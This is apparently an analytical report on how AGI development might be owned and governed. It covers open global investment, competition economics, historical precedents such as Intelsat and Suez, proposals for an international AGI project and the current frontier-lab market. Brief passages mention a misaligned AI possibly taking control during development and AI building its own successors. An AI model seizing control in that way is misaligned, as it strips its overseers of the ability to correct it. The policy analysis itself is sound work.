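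A rising share price also preserves the proportional gap between investors. According to the World Inequality Lab, the average adult in the poorest half of the world has $6,500 of wealth, and the average adult in the richest tenth has about $1 million. If each put a tenth of their wealth into an AGI company whose value then rose a hundredfold, the first would have $65,000 of shares and the second $10 million. American share portfolios gained $10.3 trillion in 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). If households gained in proportion to their holdings, the bottom half received about $110 billion.

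These calculations do not depend on whether there is one company or several, because someone with $100 to invest can put it all in one company or $20 in each of five, and the distribution of ownership stays the same. But the number of companies does affect how much of the gain goes to shareholders as profit and how much customers keep.

### What competition leaves for customers

Bostrom notes that competition may reduce companies' potential profits considerably, which would leave more for customers, but he does not estimate how much. The simplest textbook model, with straight-line demand and a constant cost per unit, provides a first estimate.

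Suppose an hour of AI work costs $20 to supply, nobody would pay more than $100 for it, and every $1 off the price sells one more hour. At a price of $20, customers would buy 80 hours. Most of them would have paid more, and the differences between what they would have paid and what they did pay add up to ½ × 80 × 80, or $3,200. This is the largest total gain the market can produce.

A single seller would charge $60 an hour, the price at which its profit is highest. It would sell 40 hours and make a profit of $1,600, half of the possible gain. Customers would keep ½ × 40 × 40, or $800, a quarter of the gain. Nobody would get the last quarter, because the seller would hold back 40 hours of work that customers value at more than $20 an hour.

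Suppose N identical companies each decide how much to supply, given what the others supply, which economists call Cournot competition. Together the companies sell N/(N + 1) of the 80 hours. Customers receive [N/(N + 1)]² of the possible gain, and the companies receive 2N/(N + 1)².

| Companies | Price | Customers' part of the gain | Companies' part | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
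| 2 | $47 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | $40 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 5 | $33 | 69% | 28% | 3% |

This matters for inclusion because spending is less concentrated than wealth. The poorest half of the world accounted for 12% of consumer spending in 2025, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, but owns only about 2% of wealth. If customers' gains followed spending and profits followed wealth, the poorest half would receive 4% of the possible gain from a single company, with only one percentage point of that coming from owning its shares, and about 9% from five companies. Replacing a monopoly with five competitors would therefore do much more for the poorest half than opening the monopoly's shares to them.

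Bostrom says that OGI is equally inclusive whether there is one company or several. That is true of ownership but, on these assumptions, not of benefits. The assumptions may overstate the benefits of competition, since people without reliable electricity or internet access will spend less on AI than on food. They could still gain from AI indirectly, through cheaper medicines or crops.

### How far AI departs from the textbook

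The model leaves out the cost of training, which each company has to pay before it sells anything. Suppose training costs each company 4% of the maximum possible gain. With five companies, each would earn 5.6% of that maximum from sales, enough to cover its training, but together they would spend 20% on training similar models. After training costs, the total gain would be 77% of the maximum with five companies, 82% with three and 71% with one. The total gain would be largest with three companies, although customers would still do best with five. If training cost each company 6%, five companies could not all cover their costs.

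Hadshar and Davidson reasoned that two developers could survive if AGI earned more than twice its training cost. In this model of Cournot competition, AGI would have to earn a monopolist at least 2.25 times that cost, because competition reduces the revenue as well as dividing it. The correction is small, but it would be much larger if the companies sold nearly identical AI models and had plenty of spare computing power, because they would undercut each other until the price approached the running cost, leaving little to pay for training. Cournot competition is a more reasonable approximation while data centres are scarce, since a company cannot take all of its rival's customers without the computers to serve them.

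A single seller could also take more than half of the gain. If it knew the most that each customer would pay and could charge exactly that, it would take the whole gain, and AGI might be good at working out those amounts. The same ability could help customers in poor countries, because the company could charge them less without lowering its prices elsewhere.

The customers in the model are often businesses, whose own customers benefit only if competition makes the businesses pass on the savings. Some of the savings would be wages that employers no longer pay, which the model counts as gains without subtracting what the workers lose. It also treats every unsold hour as a loss, although the world would be better off without some uses of AGI.

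A government that designated one company could limit its prices, as governments often do with electricity suppliers. If the price were just high enough to cover training, customers could get almost the whole gain from a single company. But the regulator would answer to the host country's voters, who benefit when foreigners pay more. The company might therefore charge competitive prices at home and monopoly prices abroad.

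### Taxes, funds, charities and the products themselves

Bostrom argues that taxes would make OGI more inclusive than the Gini coefficient indicates, because governments would spend part of the profits on people who own no shares. Shareholders' own countries could tax their dividends and capital gains. But he acknowledges that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an intergovernmental project that is exempt from such taxes. If foreigners owned 40% of an American AGI company and the United States taxed its profits at the current federal rate of 21%, 8.4% of the profits would pass from foreign owners to the American government.

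Competition reduces this tax revenue. In the textbook example, a 21% tax would collect 10.5% of the possible gain if there were one company but only 5.8% if there were five. Customers everywhere would benefit from lower prices, but the host government would lose almost half of its income from the tax. A government short of money therefore has a reason to prefer one very profitable company, even if most of the world would be better off with several.

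Pension funds can invest for people who would never open a brokerage account, but they mostly serve people in rich countries. An older report by the World Economic Forum and two companies found that seven countries held 90% of the world's pension assets: Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide democratically how to vote the shares. Buying 1% of a $5 trillion company for the poorest 2.8 billion adults would cost $50 billion, or about $18 per person. A state fund could buy the shares, but it would have to do so before investors expected the company's largest profits.

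Charities could spread the gains much further. If one owned 20% of an AGI company and distributed its share of the profits equally among everyone in the world, the Gini coefficient for the company's profits would fall from 0.91 to 0.73. That drop is several times the difference between OGI and a national project. However, a charity with a broad mission has no duty to divide its money this way, and the public could not dismiss its board if it spent the money on research or its own expansion instead.

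An AGI company might also give away some of its products or sell them at cost. Bostrom thinks that even a purely profit-seeking company could have a business reason to do this, since people who felt left out might turn against it. But he expects the host government to consider restricting sales of the most capable systems abroad, and perhaps to its own citizens. In the textbook calculation, most of the poorest half's gain comes from using AI, so they would lose more from an export ban than from being unable to buy shares. Five American companies would all be subject to the same ban, so having developers in several countries would protect foreign customers better than having many in one.

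### Whether a tiny stake would be enough

Bostrom also considers an argument that would make most of these differences unimportant. If AGI eventually let people use the resources of space, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies and someone who owned only 10 solar systems could both satisfy nearly every material want. People might not even need to own shares. If one person with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, that would be one galaxy of about 100 billion stars, or around 12 stars for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Charities that own part of an AI company could make similar gifts, as could a government that spent a fraction of one percent of its national income on foreign aid.

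The argument requires astronomical growth. The World Inequality Lab estimates that an adult in the poorest half of the world earns about $5,100 a year and one in the richest tenth about $159,300. Suppose AGI profits were ten times today's entire world income, and the poorest half owned 2% of the shares, matching their share of world wealth. Each adult in that half would receive about $12,000 a year. This would more than triple their income, but profits would have to exceed a hundred times today's world income for them to reach the richest tenth's current average. If growth fell short of that, the size of a person's stake would still matter a great deal.

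Bostrom himself says that the resources of space may be unavailable, for instance because other civilisations have a claim to them or because our world is a simulation. He adds that states, charities and generous people may behave differently after such a large change. The recipients of these gifts could not enforce them, whereas a shareholder at least has a legal claim. One reader of Bostrom's paper rejected any plan that relied on Sam Altman or an American president to leave everyone else "some scraps". With several companies, it would be more likely that at least one rich owner was generous, provided that no company took everything from the others.

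Some wants also depend on having more than other people, so greater total wealth cannot satisfy everyone. Paul Donovan, UBS's chief economist, observes that people tend to judge their wealth against that of others. States do the same with military power, and a promise of distant galaxies is unlikely to reassure a government that expects to fall behind its rival next year. Bostrom thinks shares that were already visibly rising in value might reassure it more. He adds that some people and governments will want to help run the company that leads AGI development. A tiny stake could make its owner rich but give them practically no influence over what that company builds.

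## Historical precedents and the state-run projects modelled on them

Governments have developed strategically important technology before, and most plans for a state-run AGI project are named after one of three such ventures: the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. These differed in how many countries they admitted, how much they kept secret, and whether rivals carried on outside them. Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model relies on private shareholders instead. The Suez Canal Company is a test of that idea, because it had many foreign shareholders when Egypt seized it in 1956.

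### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of American work on an atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the test. Advocates of a "Manhattan Project for AGI" mainly hope to repeat that speed.

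Few elected politicians knew about the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders had heard of it, and they learned little. Vice President Harry Truman found out after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. As a senator in 1943, Truman had inquired about a huge plant in Washington State, but stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to. The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, whose spies inside the project passed on designs that helped it test its own bomb in 1949.

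Britain's experience is a warning to any ally invited to join such a project. British scientists took part under a 1943 agreement so secret that most members of Congress did not know it existed. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it can be to stop a large project once it is under way. It began largely from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

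Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew wide attention to the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI in June 2024, in essays predicting that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It gave few details but suggested long-term federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which could speed up several companies without merging them. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in scientific research, in an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The name is therefore used for plans ranging from a single secret state laboratory to subsidies for competing companies.

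A state-run AGI project would most resemble the Manhattan Project in its desire for speed and fear of a rival, but the two differ in other ways. The government was the only possible customer for an atomic bomb, whereas AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Private companies also own almost all the specialised chips that a state project would need, so the government would have to rent, buy or seize them. Finally, a misaligned AGI could cause a disaster during development, whereas a finished bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it.

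Bostrom's main objections to a national project are that it would exclude foreign owners and put AGI in the hands of the security services. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much military work. A project as secret as the wartime one would give those powers to a few officials whom Congress could hardly supervise.

Forethought researchers William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar see a danger in the private alternative too. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), they consider what would happen if the first AGI project became so powerful that it governed the world in practice. Company boards were not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. They also expect the host government to take over a successful private project, but hastily and without involving other countries. On that view,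 the realistic choice is between a state project planned by governments and one improvised by a single government. This argument depends on a takeover being likely, and OGI is designed to make one less likely.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. The members pooled their money to build machines that few could have afforded alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider.

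Several groups have proposed a "CERN for AI". One of them, the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, presented it in 2024 as a way for the European Union to gain influence over AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres and also compared its plan with CERN. European companies and researchers would share these centres, which is much less ambitious than building AGI jointly.

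Bostrom sees three difficulties for a project that did try to build AGI. The first is keeping secrets. CERN publishes its discoveries, so it does not need to worry about their theft. An AGI project would have to protect its model weights and research methods while employing people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection.

He also doubts that such a project could keep pace with a company or a wartime national programme. CERN's record gives this doubt some support. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. That delay did little harm because the physics it was built to study does not change over time, whereas a leading AI developer could lose its lead in months.

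The third difficulty is that rival projects would continue. Unlike a second physics laboratory, which adds to what everyone knows, a second AGI project could keep the race going. A joint project might absorb much of the world's computing power and talent, but Bostrom doubts that any version governments would currently accept could gain a commanding lead. For it to become the world's only AGI project, every capable country would also have to agree to stop its own work and its companies' work. He argues that governments willing to agree to this might also do so for a company under OGI. He accepts that a joint project could be fairer than an American state project and more acceptable to other great powers.

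The CERN model suits work that is safe to publish. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* distinguishes a project to build AGI from a joint research effort on AI safety alone, which some people also call a "CERN". The safety effort is much closer to the real CERN because it could publish its results, and a rival that copied them would become less dangerous. It would not change the number of AGI developers.

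### Comsat and Intelsat

Intelsat is the most instructive precedent for a designated company, because the United States created a company to run it. In 1960 AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone system, told regulators that it planned a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought, the government feared that AT&T would build a monopoly that served rich countries and neglected the developing world, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The Defense Department favoured private ownership, which it expected to be faster. The State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership to help diplomacy and prevent a monopoly.

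Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, which authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). According to a company history (Comsat, 1978), it sold 10 million shares at $20 each in June 1964. Half went to more than 130,000 public shareholders and half to 163 telecommunications companies. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three more. AT&T owned about 29% of the shares until it sold them in 1973. The government had thus given AT&T, the potential monopolist, a large stake in Comsat but not control.

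Comsat then became the American member of Intelsat and its manager. The founding agreement of 20 August 1964, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), assigned each of 19 prospective members a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Negotiators had based these shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's figures add up to 100% only with 61.0%. Members expected the system to cost $200 million, of which Comsat's share was $122 million.

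Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. The European members together held 30.5 points, while Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so a united Europe could block these decisions. After 60 days of deadlock over the first global satellites, including their budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Comsat could then proceed with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, but not with Britain's 8.4 points alone. Forethought reports that, in practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

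New members could together take no more than 17% of the votes, so Comsat's share could not fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. But the agreement was temporary, and the United States had accepted that it would have to negotiate a permanent one. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and limited any one governor to 40% of the board's votes. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

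| Date | Comsat's position in Intelsat |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% of investment and votes |
| Minimum under the 1964 agreement | 50.6% of votes |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of the board's votes |
| 1996 | 19% of investment |

A member with 40% of the votes could still block the usual two-thirds majority. But the 1971 agreement also let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States could not veto a decision that nearly all the other governors supported. Each country had one vote in a separate assembly of governments.

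The 1996 figure comes from *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. By then Intelsat had 139 member countries. It had achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. According to Comsat's history, the price of a telephone call from New York to London fell from $12 before the first satellite to $5 or less by 1978. Intelsat charged every user the same rate for the same service. Many developing countries valued this and resisted privatisation because they doubted that private companies would serve them as well.

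Intelsat's position as the only international satellite system depended on rivals' limited access to rockets as well as on its good service. In 1965 the American government banned launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, and Western Europe had no rocket of its own able to launch large communications satellites until Ariane in 1979. The Soviet Union proposed a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it in 1971, but it stayed small. Forethought explains that Soviet satellite technology lagged behind and that most of the country's long-distance communication was domestic. The Soviet Union therefore had less reason to compete in international satellites than China now has to compete in AI.

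Members also protected Intelsat from competition at home. According to GAO, many of its owners were national telephone monopolies that controlled or influenced who could offer satellite services in their countries. Private competitors had to show that they would not cause Intelsat significant economic harm, which could mean revealing their business plans to Intelsat. Intelsat also paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. An international AGI project could get similar protection, since the governments that owned it would also regulate its competitors.

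The United States allowed private companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic. Some members complained to GAO that Intelsat made decisions too slowly for a changing market. By the late 1990s Congress wanted to privatise Intelsat, which it had helped create. The United States no longer had the votes to force the change, but it still controlled access to the most valuable market. The bill described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised.

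This change of policy put Comsat's shareholders at risk. If Intelsat failed to privatise properly, the bill would have required the United States to withdraw from it, and Comsat would have received only the book value of its stake, which was below the market value. A company that owes its position to a government can lose money when the government's aims change, even if nobody seizes the company.

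Intelsat's ownership had spread to more than 140 countries before it was privatised. Congress ordered the privatisation in 2000, as *Communication Breakdown?* recounts, and Intelsat became a private company the next year. By 2005, GAO reported, four private investors had bought it and none of its former members still owned a stake. An AGI project that began with wide ownership would need rules on resale if its founders wanted it to stay wide.

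### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) argue that Intelsat proves an international project can build a commercially and strategically important technology. They deliberately leave open whether such a project should build AGI. Hadshar had earlier concluded, in the note with Tom Davidson, that merging Western AGI projects would probably be harmful on balance. MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (January 2026) describes how such a project might work.

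Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join later. Members would agree to carry out frontier training only through the project or with its permission. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, so it could include several developers.

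MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Equity | How they obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | By investing |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | By investing |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Free, half divided equally between countries and half by population |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23% | By buying it in stages |

The plan is less inclusive than the word "international" suggests. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people but would own 67% of the project. If each country's stake were divided equally among its citizens, an American would own more than a hundred times as much as a person in a country that received only the free shares. But countries would pay nothing for those shares, so the plan is more generous than OGI to people with no money to invest.

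A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not train frontier models without permission and did not attack members. Besides its shares, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and promises that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought presents these benefits as a way to discourage theft of model weights and reckless racing. A powerful outsider would have to judge whether members would keep their promises once the project was strong enough to break them.

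The United States could win ordinary votes alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need five other founders to pass one.

The second condition is essential, but the draft treaty in Forethought's text omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% on sale and their shares were left out of the count, the American stake would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5% of the votes. The United States could then pass every major decision alone.

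MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. He concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips. The United States would then keep its half of the computing power, which might be enough to continue alone if it also obtained the weights.

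The draft treaty would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. As algorithms improve, a given capability requires less computing power, so the project would have to keep lowering this limit. It would also need inspectors to find unauthorised runs above it.

Like Intelsat's first agreement, this one would be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Postponing the hardest disputes helped Intelsat reach an agreement in two years. But in 1964 everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, so Europe had reason to expect more bargaining power later. AGI could instead make the leading country much stronger. The other members would then begin the second negotiation in a worse position than the first, and a promise to renegotiate would be worth little to them.

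Forethought identifies further differences from Intelsat. AGI matters much more to armies than communications satellites did, so the United States would have stronger reasons to withhold it. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their classified communications, whereas the same general AI model could serve a hospital and a missile command equally well. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that are currently irreplaceable for producing advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make the chips. This gives allies bargaining power, but only until the United States can replace those supplies or has enough chips.

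### Why a coalition of democracies

MacAskill prefers a group of democracies to a single country because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. If one government became authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. He thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than a single leader picked at random.

He and Hadshar also prefer such a group to a project run by every country. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and think that asking for one could make it more likely to act alone. They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Moving from one ruler to a project that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten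 or so.

The arithmetic does not show how much the excluded people matter. The second step would add more than seven billion people, far more than the first, and they would differ more in religion, income and political experience. The argument is a better reason to avoid a dictatorship than to be satisfied with nine governments.

MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% thought so. That share is not negligible, and citizens' answers to such a question are weak evidence of how their governments would vote on an AGI project's board.

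Members would have fixed, weighted votes. One vote per country would give small states too much power, while allocating votes by population could reward a country for creating huge numbers of digital citizens, if the law counted them as people. But the two authors acknowledge that fixed votes could become very unfair as real populations changed.

A coalition might also become a world government. Of the arrangements they compare, MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chips. A coalition that already included the leading military power and the main chip suppliers would face fewer such threats, so outsiders would find it harder to resist, although it would be safer against a dictator among its members.

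MacAskill tentatively considers his proposal the best feasible way to manage the transition to superintelligence, mainly because a monopoly could pause at dangerous moments. But he worries that, compared with well-regulated private development, it relies on an untested form of government and could lead to slower, worse decisions and more concentrated power. Bureaucracy could cause mistakes that allow a misaligned AI to take control, or it could let competitors catch up.

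In a footnote, he writes that he has become more hesitant since drafting the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both weaken the case for a monopoly, because a pause would be less necessary and the first project would be less likely to dominate everyone else.

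### The Suez Canal Company

Intelsat's members were mostly governments and state telephone companies, so we can learn little from its history about whether private shareholders can deter a government from seizing a company. The Suez Canal Company is a better test of that part of OGI. The comparison with AGI is the writer's own.

The Suez Canal Company built the canal, which opened in 1869, and had the right to operate it until 1968. It was an Egyptian company with its headquarters in Paris. The British government had owned about 44% of the shares since 1875, when it bought them from Egypt's ruler, and private investors, mostly French, held most of the rest. On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company. The United States and Britain had just withdrawn offers to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and Nasser said that Egypt would pay for it with the canal's income instead.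 He promised to pay shareholders the latest market price.

Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956 even though two powerful countries, Britain and France, had a financial stake in it. They froze Egyptian assets, and in the autumn they invaded Egypt in secret coordination with Israel. The United States opposed the invasion and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and the British and French troops left by the end of the year. Egypt kept the canal. In 1958 it agreed to pay shareholders about $81 million, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt.

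For most of the Suez Canal Company's life, British troops protected it more than its foreign shareholders did. The troops occupied Egypt in 1882 and stayed in the canal zone until June 1956. Nasser nationalised the company about six weeks after the last of them left. The long period without expropriation is therefore poor evidence that foreign ownership had restrained Egypt.

Even Britain and France could not reverse the canal's seizure without American support, which is the most worrying part of the story for OGI. If the United States seized AGI Corp, the listed company in Bostrom's example, foreign shareholders would have no stronger country to turn to. They might receive compensation, as the canal's owners did, but would lose any influence over the technology.

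But the case does not test Bostrom's argument about domestic owners. Egypt had sold its shares in 1875, and few influential Egyptians stood to lose much from nationalisation. AGI Corp would have many American shareholders, including some whom a president might not want to anger. On this evidence, spreading shares among voters, politicians and pension funds at home is more useful for preventing a seizure than spreading them abroad, though foreign shareholders matter more for inclusion.

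His advice to place assets in several countries holds up better, since the canal company kept the assets it held outside Egypt. Unlike a canal, an AGI company's model weights could be copied and stored abroad. That would protect the AGI company only if the host government let the copies leave and the foreign data centres had enough computing power to use them. The canal company's staff gave it less protection. Most of its foreign pilots left in September 1956, but Egypt kept ships moving with replacements. AI researchers would be harder to replace, unless the seized AI could do their work.

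### What a few cases can show

Advocates chose these precedents because they resembled what they wanted to build, and all three state-backed ventures reached their main technical goals. A fair sample would also include failures such as the Baruch Plan, which resembled an international AGI monopoly at least as closely as Intelsat did. The United States proposed the plan in 1946, and it would have had an international authority own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the United States would keep its bombs while the authority established its controls, and the plan was never adopted.

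Intelsat shows that a dominant country can share control of a strategic technology, and Suez shows that expropriation can happen despite powerful foreign shareholders, but neither case shows how likely these outcomes are. It is also hard to tell which features of a single case mattered. Intelsat had few founders, who agreed quickly; the United States had a long technical lead; and the Cold War gave it a reason to be generous. With no second Intelsat for comparison, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded without one of these conditions.

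Cases can still show which promises need checking. Britain's exclusion in 1946 is a reason to ask whether a later Congress could cancel an ally's access to AGI, and Intelsat's sale is a reason to ask who could buy the shares twenty years later. To estimate how often dispersed ownership protects a company, researchers would have to compare many companies with different kinds of owners, including companies that governments left alone. Even then, researchers would find it hard to know which governments had wanted to seize a company but decided against it, because governments seldom announce such decisions.

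## What the present AI market shows about competition

AI companies already compete in public view, so their behaviour is direct evidence about an industry with several developers, whereas satellites and canals are distant comparisons for AGI. The present market can show whether several developers stay close in capability and whether any of them slows down despite competitive pressure. But no country has a designated AGI company to compare them with, so the market cannot show whether a monopolist would have been more careful with the same technology.

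### How far apart the developers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models. Their competitors include Meta, several Chinese companies and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, although Meta has a stronger version. Such an index ranks models but doesn't measure how long the weaker company would need to catch up.

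Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead China by no more than six to twelve months, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei was explaining how much a six-week delay would hurt his company, so he had a reason to describe the race as close. But Cotra's estimate for the top companies was similar.

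METR's time horizons allow a rough check on whether the gap is growing. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of about 4.9 hours and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tasks of about 3.7 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle about 12 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 5.8 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic's lead over these rivals grew from about six weeks to nearly four months. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, so the two February models may have been level and the gap may not have grown. The safest reading is that the gap has stayed at a few months, which means a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up.

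Comparisons of public models can also miss the real leader. Anthropic had an unreleased "Model 2" by mid-July 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, two models the company had already announced. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons for holding it back. It might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other companies. Whatever the reason, competition did not force Anthropic to release it, so Hadshar and Davidson's fear that a dominant project would keep its newest model for itself already applies to a market with several developers.

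Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others that summer, because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. In the same quarter, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. When informed observers disagree about who is ahead, probably no company has a commanding lead.

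### Pressures towards one winner, and against

The amount of money required is the most obvious reason to expect fewer developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. These commitments are for future spending and do not translate directly into a share of the world's computing power, but they indicate roughly what a newcomer would have to match.

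A high cost of entry keeps newcomers out without forcing the existing companies to merge. According to Karpf, Anthropic told investors that its potential market was $30 trillion. The true figure may be far lower, since this was a sales pitch, but even $3 trillion would cover the computing commitments of three companies on Anthropic's scale.

AI that helps to build AI is a more serious threat to competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that its models develop their own successors, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable danger in such a document. Still, a company that closed the loop well before its rivals might gain a permanent lead, depending on how quickly they followed. Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement was starting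 to happen across the industry. If every company gets the same boost at the same time, none of them gains on the rest.

Control of chips and cloud services also gives some companies power over others. Google designs its own AI chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, one of its main rivals. When chips are scarce, Google could give its own models priority, although it would lose income from a very large customer. Nvidia, which sells chips to most developers, is better off with many customers that need chips quickly than with one that can bargain over the price.

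Copying works in the opposite direction. A developer can "distil" a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, or it can steal weights and research methods. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, the followers' speed depends partly on the leader's, and a lead is harder to extend than it looks. But distillation requires access to the model, so if a leader keeps its best system private, followers have to rely on theft and their own ideas.

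Researchers take what they know to new employers, and investors who missed the chance to back one company will fund another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was one of the three leading AI companies. This is good evidence that OpenAI's early lead did not protect it from competition by well-funded former staff, but weaker evidence that anyone could do the same now, because a serious attempt costs much more.

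Open-weight models let customers avoid the leading companies altogether. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, which gave them a reason to emphasise how widely the models were used, and a few well-known examples do not show what share of the market uses them. Still, their account suggests that a designated American company would not automatically have a monopoly over American customers, because they could download a free alternative unless the government stopped them.

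Open-weight models limit the prices leading developers can charge more than they limit those developers' power. A company can use a Chinese model that is some months old for most office work, but it could not use that model to check what the leader's newest system was doing. Together, these pressures explain why the industry has settled at a handful of developers. They give little reason to expect either many more developers or a single winner soon, unless one company is first to automate AI research.

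### What rivalry has done to safety

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. By June the company's research institute had written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The institute argued that a company stopping alone would only change who was in front, and might let the least cautious developers catch up.

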